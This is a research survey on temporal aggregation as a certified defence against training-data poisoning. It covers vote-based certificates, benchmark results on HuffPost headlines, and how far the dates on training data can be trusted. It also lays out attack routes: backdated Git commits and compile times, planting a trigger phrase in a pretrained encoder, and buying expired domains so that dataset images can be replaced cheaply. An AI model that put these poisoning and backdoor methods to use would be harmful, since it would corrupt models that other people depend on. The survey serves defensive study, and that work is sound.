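For a single burst, this count is the one in Wang and Feizi's theorem for duration. If every poisoned period stands alone, the count is $mn$. Two bursts of two months each, with $n = 3$, reach at most eight classifiers. The 20 to 4 vote withstands them, although multiplying four months by three would give a limit of twelve.

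The table compares the limits for a unanimous vote of 24 monthly classifiers, with ties going to the winner.

| Months of data per classifier ($n$) | Longest earliness certified (months) | Longest duration certified (months) | Poisoned months certified in any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

Scattered attacks are thus a reason to keep $n$ small, even though each classifier then has less data.

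Looking at how the affected classifiers vote can improve these limits. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, do this for a defence that splits the data by content into many small parts and trains several overlapping classifiers on each part. They add up how much each poisoned part could reduce the winner's lead, counting two votes for each affected classifier that votes for the winner, one for each that votes for a third label, and zero for each that already votes for the rival.

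The same calculation works for months. Suppose $n = 3$ and the vote is 16 to 8, a lead of eight, with every third classifier dissenting. One poisoned month reaches three consecutive classifiers, but one of them already dissents, so the month can cut the lead by at most four. Two poisoned months can then produce at most a tie, and the winner keeps its place. By the simple count, a month could cut the lead by up to six, so only one poisoned month would be certified.

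*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) counts sources of data in a similar way. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. The defence trains several models on random groups of clients and takes a vote among their predictions. The guarantee holds for a bounded number of malicious clients, whatever data each of them uses. An attacker may be able to register extra clients, but can't create extra months when the training data is divided by date.

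A count of poisoned months shares one weakness with duration, because both have to include any months in which a poisoned model influenced what honest users wrote.

A different voting rule might also give larger certificates. When the data is split by content, the two-stage vote in *Run-Off Election* (2023) certifies more predictions than a plain majority vote. Applying it to classifiers from different periods would need a new proof of how much damage consecutive affected classifiers can do in both stages.

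### The cost of training and voting

Training these models takes little computation compared with retraining on the full archive each month. A developer who retrains on all past data at the end of every month processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 24 = 300$ months of data over two years, while temporal aggregation with $n = 1$ processes 24 months of data. With larger $n$, each month of data is used $n$ times, but the computation per update doesn't grow with the archive.

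Predictions take more computation, because every input has to go through $k$ models instead of one. Lyu and colleagues measured training and prediction times for Street and Kim's method, which has a similar structure. One of their tasks was to predict which computing jobs in a Google data centre would fail, using small neural networks and 28 days of records. Retraining every day on the latest 14 days took 36,419 seconds in total. Training one network per day and letting up to 14 of them vote took 5,415 seconds, but increased the time spent on predictions from 0.8 to 24.7 seconds.

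Voting does not always reduce training time. On a second task, predicting disk failures with up to 18 monthly voters, the total training time for neural networks rose from 8,720 to 12,744 seconds, and predictions took 23 times as long. Slower predictions matter more when people use the model often. Prediction was a small part of the total computation in these tests, but a popular service could use far more computation to answer queries than to train the model.

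Smaller base classifiers can recover some of the lost speed. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* suggests dividing the width of each network layer by $\sqrt{k}$. Since computation grows roughly with the square of the width, $k$ narrow networks should together need about as much computation as one wide network. In a test on 1.28 million small photographs, split among the networks by content, a single network took 5.3 hours to train and 13.6 seconds to classify 50,000 images. Sixteen narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train and 77.9 seconds to classify the same images. Classification took nearly six times as long, whereas sixteen full-width networks should take about sixteen times as long. It still slowed down partly because computation in the final layer, which has an output for each of 1,000 labels, shrinks only in proportion to the width, not its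 square.

Another drawback is that the theorems require training to be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same model. Otherwise, a classifier whose training data was not poisoned might still vote differently in the clean and poisoned cases. To make training deterministic, Levine and Feizi sort the samples beforehand and fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They use a different seed for each classifier so the classifiers are less likely to make the same mistakes.

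Fixing the seed may not be enough on graphics processors, which add many numbers in parallel. Computers round each sum, so the order of addition matters. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8$, which comes out as zero in single precision, while subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct $10^{-6}$. In training, such differences can accumulate and produce a different model. *DASH* reports that forcing the processor to add in a fixed order can reduce the speed of one major step in training language models by up to 37.9%, and that better scheduling makes the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster.

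For smaller models, exact reproducibility can add almost no training time. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that the general deterministic setting in PyTorch, a common software library, adds 20% to 30% to training time, while replacing only the operation that caused the differences adds about 1%. *CertiSum* (2026) achieves bit-for-bit identical training of an 8-billion-parameter language model across AMD and NVIDIA chips.

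Determinism matters less for a guarantee about earliness if the developer trained and stored each classifier at the end of its period. An attacker who starts in June can't change a model that has been in storage since May, even if nobody could reproduce that model exactly. A guarantee about duration also relies on classifiers trained after the attack ended, and for these the developer needs to know that the same clean data would have produced the same model.

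## How well did the method work when tested, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Wang and Feizi tested temporal aggregation on news headlines. The task is to predict from a headline which section of the website HuffPost carried the article, such as Politics, Travel or World News. HuffPost suits this test because its archive lists each article's section and publication date. *News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) describes a collection of about 210,000 headlines from that archive. Only about 10,000 of them date from after May 2018, because HuffPost stopped maintaining an extensive archive that year. Misra recommends the years 2012 to 2017 for studying change over time.

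The benchmark contains 191,939 of these headlines in 41 categories, covering 71 months ending in December 2017. Wang and Feizi simulate a developer who collects headlines continuously and updates the model every month. They test each updated model on the following month's headlines. Testing covers 91,329 headlines and starts in month 36, early in 2015, because 24 classifiers trained on twelve months each need 35 months of data in total.

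In each base classifier, a pretrained language model called RoBERTa turns a headline into a list of numbers, called features, and a linear classifier learns which features go with which category. Training changes only the linear classifier. With a base coverage of one month ($n = 1$), each base classifier learns from about 2,700 headlines on average, or roughly 66 per category.

### Robust fraction

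Since a certificate can protect a wrong answer, Wang and Feizi measure the robust fraction. This is the share of test samples that the defence classifies correctly and can also certify against attacks up to a given limit. If $N$ headlines have correct categories $y_i$, predictions $\hat y_i$ and certificates of $w_i$ months, the robust fraction for a limit of $w$ months is

$$\text{RF}(w) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i \text{ and } w_i \ge w]$$

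The robust fraction $\text{RF}(w)$ equals ordinary accuracy at $w = 0$ and can only fall as $w$ grows. No attack within the limit can push accuracy on the test headlines below $\text{RF}(w)$. Accuracy under a real attack would probably be higher, because the robust fraction allows for the most damaging attack on each headline separately, while a real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned data for all of them.

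The baseline accuracy was 54.09%. With $n = 1$ and 24 voters ($k = 24$), Wang and Feizi certified a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Both ranges are fairly close to the 12-month maximum for 24 voters.

A headline counts towards the robust fraction at eleven months of earliness only if at least twelve of the thirteen oldest classifiers label it correctly. Those classifiers were trained on headlines published 12 to 24 months before the one they classify. Long certificates therefore go to headlines that a model could already have classified correctly a year or two earlier.

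An accuracy of 54% is modest, though the task is harder than it may sound. The classifier uses only the headline, and some of the 41 categories overlap, such as Wellness and Healthy Living. Random guessing would be right 2.4% of the time.

A more serious comparison is with a classifier that always answers "Politics", the largest category. Misra's full collection has 35,602 Politics headlines, and even if they all fell in the test period, this classifier would be right at most 39% of the time, so the baseline clearly learned something. But 24 such classifiers would always agree, so their robust fraction would stay at its starting value up to the twelve-month limit. Part of a robust fraction can therefore come from voters that tend to predict a common category, and a breakdown by category is more useful to a developer than the total.

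### More voters or more data per voter

Wang and Feizi tried 20 combinations of $n$ and $k$. A larger $k$ allows longer certificates. A larger $n$ gives each classifier more training data but shortens the certificates for duration.

Both changes also make the training data older. If every month has about the same number of headlines, the average age of the data behind a vote, counted back from the month of the test headline, is

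$$\frac{n + k}{2} \text{ months}$$

For the same average data age, a developer gets much more protection from many classifiers trained on short periods than from fewer classifiers trained on long ones. The average age is 6.5 months for a single classifier trained on the last twelve months, 12.5 months for 24 classifiers with one month of data each, and 18 months for 24 classifiers with twelve months each. Thirteen classifiers with twelve months each also average 12.5 months, but they cannot certify any duration, because a single poisoned month would reach twelve of the thirteen.

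Narrow classifiers have little training data for rare categories. Education, the smallest category in Misra's collection, has 1,014 headlines, or at most about 14 a month if spread evenly over the 71 months.

### Why older data costs accuracy

In this benchmark, training on more data sometimes made a classifier less accurate, though more data usually helps. When Wang and Feizi widened the training window from one month to twelve, accuracy on Travel headlines rose from 52.30% to 62.26%, while accuracy on World News headlines fell from 59.00% to 25.56%. The cause is distribution shift, a change over time in the data a model receives. Travel writers use much the same words every year, so eleven more months of headlines provide useful examples. World news follows current events, so a classifier trained on last year's headlines can learn associations that no longer hold.

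HuffPost's coverage also changed. Misra found that wellness, parenting and beauty were prominent in 2013, and politics, world news and entertainment in 2017. A classifier trained on older headlines learns the older mix of topics, so it may predict a growing category too rarely.

Some HuffPost categories did not exist for the whole period. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes another benchmark built from the same source, and only 11 categories appear in every year of its data. (Some of the others may be missing only from the years after 2017, when the archive thins out.) A classifier trained before a category existed cannot choose it. To certify a prediction against an earliness of six months, at least six classifiers older than the newest six must vote for it, so HuffPost must have had the category for at least a year. The defence cannot certify a prediction against $w$ months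 of poisoning until the evidence for it has been available for $2w$ months.

Yao and colleagues tested how well a model trained on older data handles newer data by training on headlines up to 2015 from their 11 categories. Accuracy was 79.40% on unseen headlines from the training years and 70.42% on headlines from later years. They also tested 13 existing training methods, including several meant to cope with changing data, on this and other tasks with dated samples, such as sorting satellite images by land use and predicting deaths in hospital. Performance fell by 20% on average from the training years to later ones, and none of the methods closed the gap. A developer who relies on older data for security therefore can't expect a better training method to prevent the loss of accuracy.

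The same problem affects general web text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained language models with 411 million parameters on text from a single year each. They did this for every year covered by three large collections of web pages, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Each model trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, so the models differ in the age of their data and not in its amount. If $L(s, t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of a model trained on text from year $s$, the cost of using the wrong year is the excess loss

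$$\Delta L(s, t) = L(s, t) - L(t, t)$$

Subtracting $L(t, t)$ corrects for some years' text being harder to predict than others'. In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly as the gap between the years widened, and it grew faster when the model came from the earlier year. For example, a model trained on 2015 text has a higher excess loss on 2020 text than a 2020 model has on 2015 text. A defence based on dates always works in the direction with the higher excess loss, because it uses older data to handle newer inputs.

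Some of this shift comes from changes in which websites are collected, rather than in what people write. Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest yearly change in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover many more websites. A developer who keeps collecting from the same sources may be able to avoid this part of the loss in accuracy.

Recent data also helped with labelled examples, a setting closer to the headline task. Thomas and colleagues adjusted an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability, using a fixed number of labelled examples. Taking those examples only from the most recent year, rather than from all earlier years, improved results the next year by an average of 2.63 percentage points. This effect is much smaller than the collapse on World News.

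How far back the training data should go again depends on the subject. Models pretrained on only the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's general web text and medical abstracts better than models pretrained on all past web text. For scientific papers from other fields, neither had a clear advantage.

### Choosing the window without helping the attacker

The best window varies, so a developer will want to choose $n$ and $k$ by testing, and recent tests are the best guide. Thomas and colleagues found that choosing by the latest year's results identified the better of their two pretraining windows in 97% of cases. With results five years old, the figure for general web text fell to 51%, close to chance.

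However, an attacker is most likely to have poisoned the most recent data. If the developer resets $n$ and $k$ every month using the newest labelled headlines, someone who poisons those headlines can influence the choice and so affect every vote at once. Wang and Feizi's theorems treat $n$ and $k$ as fixed. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to set them in advance, or choose them using only data older than the attack, and accept that the choice may be out of date.

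### The part that the guarantee leaves out

All the classifiers in the benchmark rely on features from RoBERTa, which itself learned by predicting hidden words in more than 160 gigabytes of English text (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*). Almost half of that text, 76 gigabytes, comes from 63 million news articles that a crawler downloaded between September 2016 and February 2019. Another 38 gigabytes comes from web pages whose links on Reddit had at least three upvotes. Strangers could have written much of this text, and they could easily have arranged three upvotes for a link.

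The certificates don't cover poison in the text used to pretrain RoBERTa. If an attacker had used that text to teach RoBERTa to give any headline with a certain phrase the features of a travel story, all 24 classifiers would receive the same misleading features. They might then all predict the same wrong category, even though each had trained on clean headlines from a different month.

Replacing RoBERTa, which the defense does not protect, with a network trained from scratch each month would close this gap, but would probably lower accuracy a lot. RoBERTa probably accounts for much of the accuracy on the benchmark, and a month of headlines is very little text from which to learn English.

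The dates of RoBERTa's training data may also distort the results. The simulated developer works from 2012 to 2017, but RoBERTa's news articles run to 2019. They overlap with the last 16 months of testing and continue for more than a year after it ends. A classifier meant to learn only from 2014 headlines therefore uses features from a model trained on news of later events. Because that news includes names and topics from 2017, the features could help old classifiers label new headlines, and the benchmark may understate how much distribution shift reduces accuracy. A fairer test would use a feature extractor trained only on text from before 2015.

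A developer using RoBERTa today is in a better position because its training data ended in February 2019, so an attack that began in 2026 can't have affected it. A certificate for eleven months of earliness therefore holds in full, but a certificate for duration does not, because a short attack could have taken place while Liu and colleagues were collecting their text. The features also get older every year, which lowers accuracy again.

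### What nobody has tested yet

Wang and Feizi computed certificates but did not run attacks, so their results don't measure how far accuracy would fall in practice, either for headlines that have no certificate or under attacks that last longer than the limit, such as one of thirteen months.

All the results also come from one news site, HuffPost. Its headlines change with events and its editors' decisions, whereas spam senders change their messages to get past classifiers, so old classifiers might lose accuracy faster on spam. In a field where the inputs hardly change, the defence could reduce accuracy much less than it does here.

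By December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the benchmark or a test of temporal aggregation on other data. Wang and Feizi's next study, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a larger set of photographs but tested the method that splits data by content. It mentions temporal aggregation only as related work. Bose and colleagues call Wang and Feizi's setting the closest to their own, but they developed a different kind of certificate and did not test the voting method.

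## Where do dates for training data come from, and how accurate are they?

Wang and Feizi suggest three sources of birth dates for training data. A company can record when its users create data, a developer who scrapes other websites can copy their upload dates, and a developer who collects data continuously can record when each sample first appears. These dates can be wrong even when nobody falsifies them.

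A sample's birth date can be much later than the date its text was written. If a library puts a letter from 1890 online in 2026, the sample's birth date is in 2026, because anyone who handled the text before then could have changed it.

The direction of a dating error matters more than its size. If a poisoned sample's date is too early, the poison enters data that the developer believes is older than the attack, and guarantees about earliness and duration can both fail. If the date is too late, the older data stays clean and a guarantee about earliness still holds, but a guarantee about duration can fail because the attack may appear to last longer than it did.

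### Who sets the date

The table sorts dates by who sets them, assuming that nobody forges any.

| Date | Who sets it | Where it exists | Can poison get too early a date? | Can poison get too late a date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | The company receiving the data | Messages, ratings and reports from the company's own users | Only if later changes keep the old date | No |
| Upload time | The platform hosting the content | Forums, social networks, photo and video sites | Yes, if users can edit old posts | No |
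| Publication date | The website's owner | Most news articles, many other pages | Yes, if the page changes later | Yes, through mistakes |
| Revision history | The platform storing the versions | Wikipedia and similar sites | No | Yes, if poison stays in later versions |
| First-seen date | The collector | Anything the collector saves | No | Yes, if the collector finds it late |
| File metadata | Whoever made or catalogued the file | Photos, documents, scanned books | Yes | Yes |

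Server logs are the most reliable source of dates, because the company's own clock records when data arrives. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) points out that content from users typically has such timestamps even if the company does not publish them. A labelled sample should be dated by when its label arrived, which may be later than when its content did. Suppose a message reaches a spam filter's developer in March and a user marks it "not spam" in June. If the developer files the labelled sample under March, an attacker who starts in June can change the March data just by labelling old messages.

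The same thing happens on a platform where people can edit an old post without changing its upload date. A revision history avoids this by storing every version with its own time. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia's revision history to recover monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. An attacker who edits an article in June can't change the version from May.

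Later versions of a page can contain text much older than their dates. If nobody notices a false sentence added in March, and someone corrects a comma in August, the false sentence will appear in a version dated August. The attacker was active for one day, but the poisoned versions run from March to August. To fix this, a developer would have to date each passage by the revision that introduced it, rather than dating the whole page.

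File metadata usually records when someone made a file, which can be long before anyone could collect it. A book's catalogue date can likewise be older than some of the text in its scan. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which describes a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, reports that modern libraries had added ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors to the scanned books. Filters removed much of this text but could not guarantee to remove all of it. If library staff can accidentally put new text under an old date, the catalogue date does not protect against someone doing it on purpose.

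### First-seen dates

Let $a$ be the period in which some content became available and $c$ the period in which the collector first saved it. The collector can't save content that isn't available yet, so $a \le c$. If an attack runs from period $s$ to period $e$, every sample that the attacker inserts satisfies

$$s \le a \le c$$

No poisoned sample can have a first-seen date from before the attack. But the first-seen date $c$ can be later than the end of the attack $e$, because the collector may find the sample long after the attacker has stopped.

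Suppose an attacker posts 300 pages on one day in March. A crawler finds 200 of them in March, 80 in May and the last 20 in August. If collection ends in August, the measured earliness is six months, which is correct. The measured duration is also six months, although the attack lasted one day. If the crawler had found none of the pages until May, the measured earliness would have been four months. This underestimate would help the defender, because a certificate for four months would cover an attack that began six months before collection ended.

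First-seen dates also limit what an attacker can achieve by deleting content. Suppose a site publishes an article in January and an attacker persuades the site's owner to take it down in March. If the collector saved the article in January, the deletion has no effect. If the collector would not have found it until April, the deletion only removes a sample that would have been dated April, after the attack began. But if a developer visits the site in April and sorts articles by publication date, the deletion removes a sample from the January data, which is dated before the attack.

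A guarantee about duration can survive if the delays are short. If the collector finds all new content within $L$ periods, an attack lasting $w$ periods produces first-seen dates that span at most

$$w + L$$

periods. With delays of up to three months, a duration certificate for twelve months covers attacks of up to nine months. Twelve months is the most that 24 monthly classifiers can certify, so if some pages take a year to turn up, no guarantee about duration is left. The developer could throw away pages that turn up late, but recognising them means trusting their publication dates.

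For news, the delays are short. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, processed 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, whose crawler continuously follows the feeds in which news sites announce new articles. The archive gained 11.6 million articles in an average month. The number crawled in a month and the number published in it typically differed by less than a million, and the crawler reached most articles in the month of publication. (The totals can match even when individual articles land in the wrong month, so the share of late articles could be higher than the difference suggests.)

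*ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) reports even shorter delays, measured while reconstructing data missing from GDELT, a database of world news. Among articles with a publication time exact to the minute, the median delay before capture was 1.2 hours for Common Crawl and 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine, another web archive. These medians exclude articles that neither archive captured.

General web pages can take much longer to appear in a crawl. Common Crawl usually releases a new general crawl every one or two months, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, and a crawler can miss a page several times before finding it.

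The collector must also attach the date to the saved content, not to its web address. If a developer downloads a page in 2021, downloads it again in 2026 and keeps the 2021 date, an attacker has had five years to change the text.

### Which pretraining datasets have dates?

Many open pretraining datasets come from Common Crawl, whose records include the time of each download. A developer can use those times if the makers of the dataset kept them.

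*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for studying how language models can keep up with new data. The dataset splits Common Crawl into 114 parts, from May 2013 to July 2024, each named after the month in which Common Crawl released it. These dates are slightly too late because each release comes after the crawl, but they can still support a guarantee that the data was collected no later than its date.

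FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, records crawl times for only some pages. In sample rows from Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, the date field is empty, but the file names show that the pages came from a May 2013 crawl. Some subsets had no date column when a contributor, lhoestq, proposed adding one in *Add "date" column to "default" subset*.

Thomas and colleagues could sort three collections by year: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and the first version of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). They left out the second version of Nemotron-CC because it has no date field.

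The second version would still not be usable if the missing field were added. It contains web text that a language model has rephrased, and NVIDIA removed duplicates across the whole collection. Both steps can let recent data influence samples that look old.

The rephrasing model may have learned from text newer than the page it rewrites. If an attacker poisoned that model in 2025, its version of a page from 2014 could contain the poison. The birth date of the rephrased text should therefore be the day the model produced it.

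An attacker can remove old data from a training set if the software that removes duplicates keeps only the newest copy of each page. Suppose that in June 2026 an attacker reposts a clean page from 2019. The software deletes the 2019 copy, so the attacker has changed the 2019 data without forging any date. Keeping the oldest copy prevents this.

Li and colleagues avoided such effects by never letting data from later months affect data from earlier ones. They removed duplicates only within each month, and they left out a standard quality filter because its makers had trained it on data from all months. They did this to simulate a developer without access to future data, but it also keeps an attacker's later pages from affecting earlier months. The drawback is that the same page can appear in many months, so a single poisoned page could show up in a dozen months of data. Each date records when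 the crawler collected the page, which may not be the first time it did so. A developer who wants the date each page was first collected would have to compare each new page with all the older ones and drop exact copies.

### Old text in new crawls

Text can be years older than its crawl date. Cheng and colleagues showed this in 2024 while studying why language models often seem less up to date than their developers report. They measured how well each model predicted different monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The RedPajama model was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it was best at predicting versions from around mid-2019.

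To find out why, they searched the training data for text resembling the articles and matched each result to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Most came from web crawls, and a 2023 crawl can contain versions from as early as 2016. Some of this text comes from websites that copy Wikipedia. The RefinedWeb dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained Wikipedia articles. Deduplication software had also missed many copies, including some that differed only in spacing.

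Copies like these can greatly extend an attack. Suppose a false sentence stays on Wikipedia for an hour in 2019, and another site copies the article during that hour. Common Crawl might save that copy in 2019 and again, with slightly different formatting, in 2023. The hour-long attack then spans four years of data, though the data from before 2019 is still clean.

Changes in a crawler's coverage also produce late dates. When Common Crawl expanded in 2017, the number of websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections that Thomas and colleagues studied. A page published in 2012 on one of the new sites would get a first-seen date of 2017 or later.

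Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) knowingly accepted this error in *TiMoE*, where they sorted FineWeb-Edu by crawl time to train models without information about later events. They acknowledge that each group of pages may include older text, but they only needed to keep out later text, and sorting by crawl time does that. A guarantee that text existed by a certain date likewise requires only that the text is no newer than its assigned date.

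### Old dates on new text

The opposite error, new text under an old date, is more dangerous and is common when people download old pages today. Researchers who test forecasting systems know the problem well. They ask a system about past events and try to show it only earlier documents, often by setting a date limit in a search engine.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* why such limits fail. Website owners update pages without changing the publication date. Comments, advertisements and sidebars add current material to old articles. Sometimes the search engine has no reliable record of when a page first appeared. One search for pages from January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

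El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often searches limited to dates before a cutoff return pages with later information. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and used each question's opening date as its cutoff. For each question, they collected about 100 pages through Google searches limited to earlier dates. A language model found information from after the cutoff in 33.2% of the 38,879 pages. The rate for DuckDuckGo was similar, at 34.5% of 34,454 pages.

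Older cutoffs gave worse results, probably because the pages had had more time to change:

| Year of cutoff | Google pages with later information |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% |
| 2022 | 46.5% |
| 2023 | 34.5% |
| 2025 | 26.6% |

Their examples match the explanations from Paleka and colleagues. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 had no new information in its main text, but a list of related articles beside it described a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A developer who relied on that marked date would have accepted the page as old.

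These percentages don't apply to the web as a whole, because the searches concerned wars, elections and other developing events, and so favoured pages that someone keeps updating. A random sample would contain many more pages that nobody has touched in years. The judge's rating of how much a page revealed also matched the human rating only 76% of the time in a test on 134 pages. On the other hand, El Lahib and colleagues could detect a change only if it revealed something about later events, so this kind of audit would miss a trigger phrase that an attacker added to an old page without mentioning any event.

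The flaw in all these pages is that they were downloaded long after the date they carry. A copy saved in 2021 can't contain a sidebar from 2023. El Lahib and colleagues therefore recommend using dated snapshots of the web, although they did not test how well that works. The problem also affects tables of numbers. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer contain the original figures. A model trained on "1999 data" from such a database would learn from numbers published three years later.

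Many web pages have no exact publication time. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) examined 7,553 web addresses that AI systems had used as sources for answers and found a publication time for 87.2% of them. For 3,043 addresses the time was exactly midnight, which suggests that the site had recorded only the day. The day is precise enough for a defence that measures time in months, but the 12.8% of pages with no publication time found would need a date from another source.

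Klimin compared the stated publication times of 281,620 news articles with archive records and found that an archive had saved 2.9% of the articles before their stated time. Klimin suggests errors in reading the date, or changes to the page, as possible causes. This check can only find dates that are too late, because a page whose stated date is too early looks like one the archive was slow to find. The true share of wrong dates could therefore be well above 2.9%, and the check misses the errors that would break a guarantee that data is at least as old as its stated date.

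Wang and Feizi argue that an attacker might submit a poisoned headline to HuffPost but could not choose its date. This is reasonable for new articles, but someone might still change an old headline before a collector downloads the archive.

### Which data has usable dates?

Defenses that rely on dates are best suited to data that users send directly to the developer. A company that trains a spam filter on its users' reports, or a chatbot on their ratings, can record when each report or rating arrives and store a copy. It can then use guarantees about both earliness and duration.

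A developer who collects news and Wikipedia continuously can also use both guarantees for them. News would need an allowance of perhaps a month for articles discovered late, and the duration guarantee for Wikipedia would need dates for individual passages.

Stored crawls of the general web support only the guarantee about earliness, that the text existed by the date of the crawl. The developer can use a crawl made by someone else, but has to trust that the archive has not changed since. More than a decade of Common Crawl is therefore usable, as long as later processing has not mixed data from different months. A fresh download of old pages, sorted by their stated dates, supports neither guarantee.

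If a dataset has no dates, the developer can still rely on the date they downloaded it. If they saved a copy in 2025, an attack that began in 2026 can't have changed it. But the whole dataset then counts as a single period, so the developer can't use it to train the separate monthly classifiers that temporal aggregation needs.

A pretrained model that all the classifiers share needs a date too. The "knowledge cutoff" that AI companies publish is a poor choice because, as Paleka and colleagues note, it may describe only the pretraining data, while later training can use newer data. They recommend the release date as a safe upper limit on the age of the data, as long as the model's parameters have not changed since. A defender can use this date even if nobody outside the company knows what data the model learned from.

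## Can an attacker give poisoned data a false date?

An attacker can give poisoned data a false date if the developer relies on a date that the attacker can write, or on a place whose contents the attacker can change. Honest mistakes also produce wrong dates, but an attacker can choose an error that puts poison in the data the developer trusts most. The attacker might state a false date, put new content at an address that the developer associates with old content, get old content deleted before the developer downloads it, or tamper with the archive used to verify a date. Any of these can violate Wang and Feizi's assumption that an attack starting in June can't change the data from May.

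### Stating a false date

The owner of a website can print any publication date on a page. Software history is just as easy to falsify, because Git, the program most programmers use to record changes to their code, takes the date of each change (a "commit") from the author's computer, and the author can set that date to anything. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, lists false commit dates in its catalogue of attack patterns as a way to make a fake project look regularly maintained. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) gives the harmless example of the Go programming language, whose recorded history begins in 1972, decades before Git existed, with a commit that pays tribute to the programmer Brian Kernighan.

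Git protects a history that other people already have copies of. The identifier of each commit depends on its content, its date and the commits before it, so nobody can insert a commit into the middle without changing the identifier of every later commit. But an attacker can invent a whole history. If someone uploads a project in June 2026 with commits dated from 2015 to 2020, a developer who sorts code by commit date will file it under those years.

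Malware research has measured how unreliable such dates are in practice. A Windows program carries a compile time, which is supposed to record when someone turned the source code into a finished program. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, examined 2.9 million files, half of them malicious. They called a compile time obviously bad if it met any of these conditions:

- It was blank, before 1995, or in 2030 or later.
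- It was more than a day after the file's first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files.
- It appeared, identical to the second, at least 1,000 times in the collection.

In the training portion of the data, 45% of the malicious files and 24% of the benign ones had obviously wrong timestamps. Dates that are too late wouldn't hurt a defence based on dates, because they keep poison out of the old data. But about 17% of the malicious files and 8% of the benign ones were dated before 1995 (a blank timestamp is read as 1970).

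Many of these errors are probably innocent. Some programmers replace the compile time with a fixed marker so that building the same code twice gives identical files, and some build programs on virtual machines whose clocks keep resetting to an old date. But Raff and Kapoor also list many groups that falsified dates. The most relevant case is POSHSPY, a backdoor that set the dates of the programs it downloaded to before 2013 to exploit security tools that considered a file's age. If developers trust old training data, attackers have the same reason to backdate poisoned data.

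Raff and Kapoor trained a classifier that was very good at recognising obviously bad timestamps from the rest of the file, but it would be less useful against an attacker who picks a plausible date. They also tried to predict when each file had first appeared. On the main test set, even the best model had a median error of about five months, for files collected over roughly a year. None of their methods could put the files in a useful order. A developer may therefore be able to tell that a date is wrong but not what the right one is.

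An attacker could also exploit a true creation date. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) compares the date an Android app's code was last changed with the date the app was first submitted to VirusTotal. When someone republishes old malware, the code date is old even though the malware has only just reappeared. An attacker could therefore collect old apps and submit them today with false labels, and their creation dates would be correct even though the mislabelled samples were new.

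The remedy is to ignore any date the uploader can set and use the time when the hosting service or the collector first received the sample and its label. If no such record exists, the sample should be grouped with the newest data, whatever its stated date. This will put much legitimate old material in the wrong period, but it keeps backdated poison out of the old data.

### New content at an old address

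Many image datasets are too large, or raise too many legal problems, for their maintainers to distribute the images. Instead, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images. Whoever controls an address can change the image there after the list is published. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. If a dataset is released in 2021 and downloaded in 2026, any image in it could have changed in between, even though the data may appear to date from 2021.

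Gaining control of an address can be cheap. When the owner of a domain name, such as example.org, stops paying for it, anyone can take it over. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would have bought domains serving between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset's images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 of the 408 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01%.

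Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired:

| Dataset | Year of release | Images on expired domains |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% |

COYO-700M is an exception. Its maintainers took nearly a year to collect it, so some domains expired before the list came out. On the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

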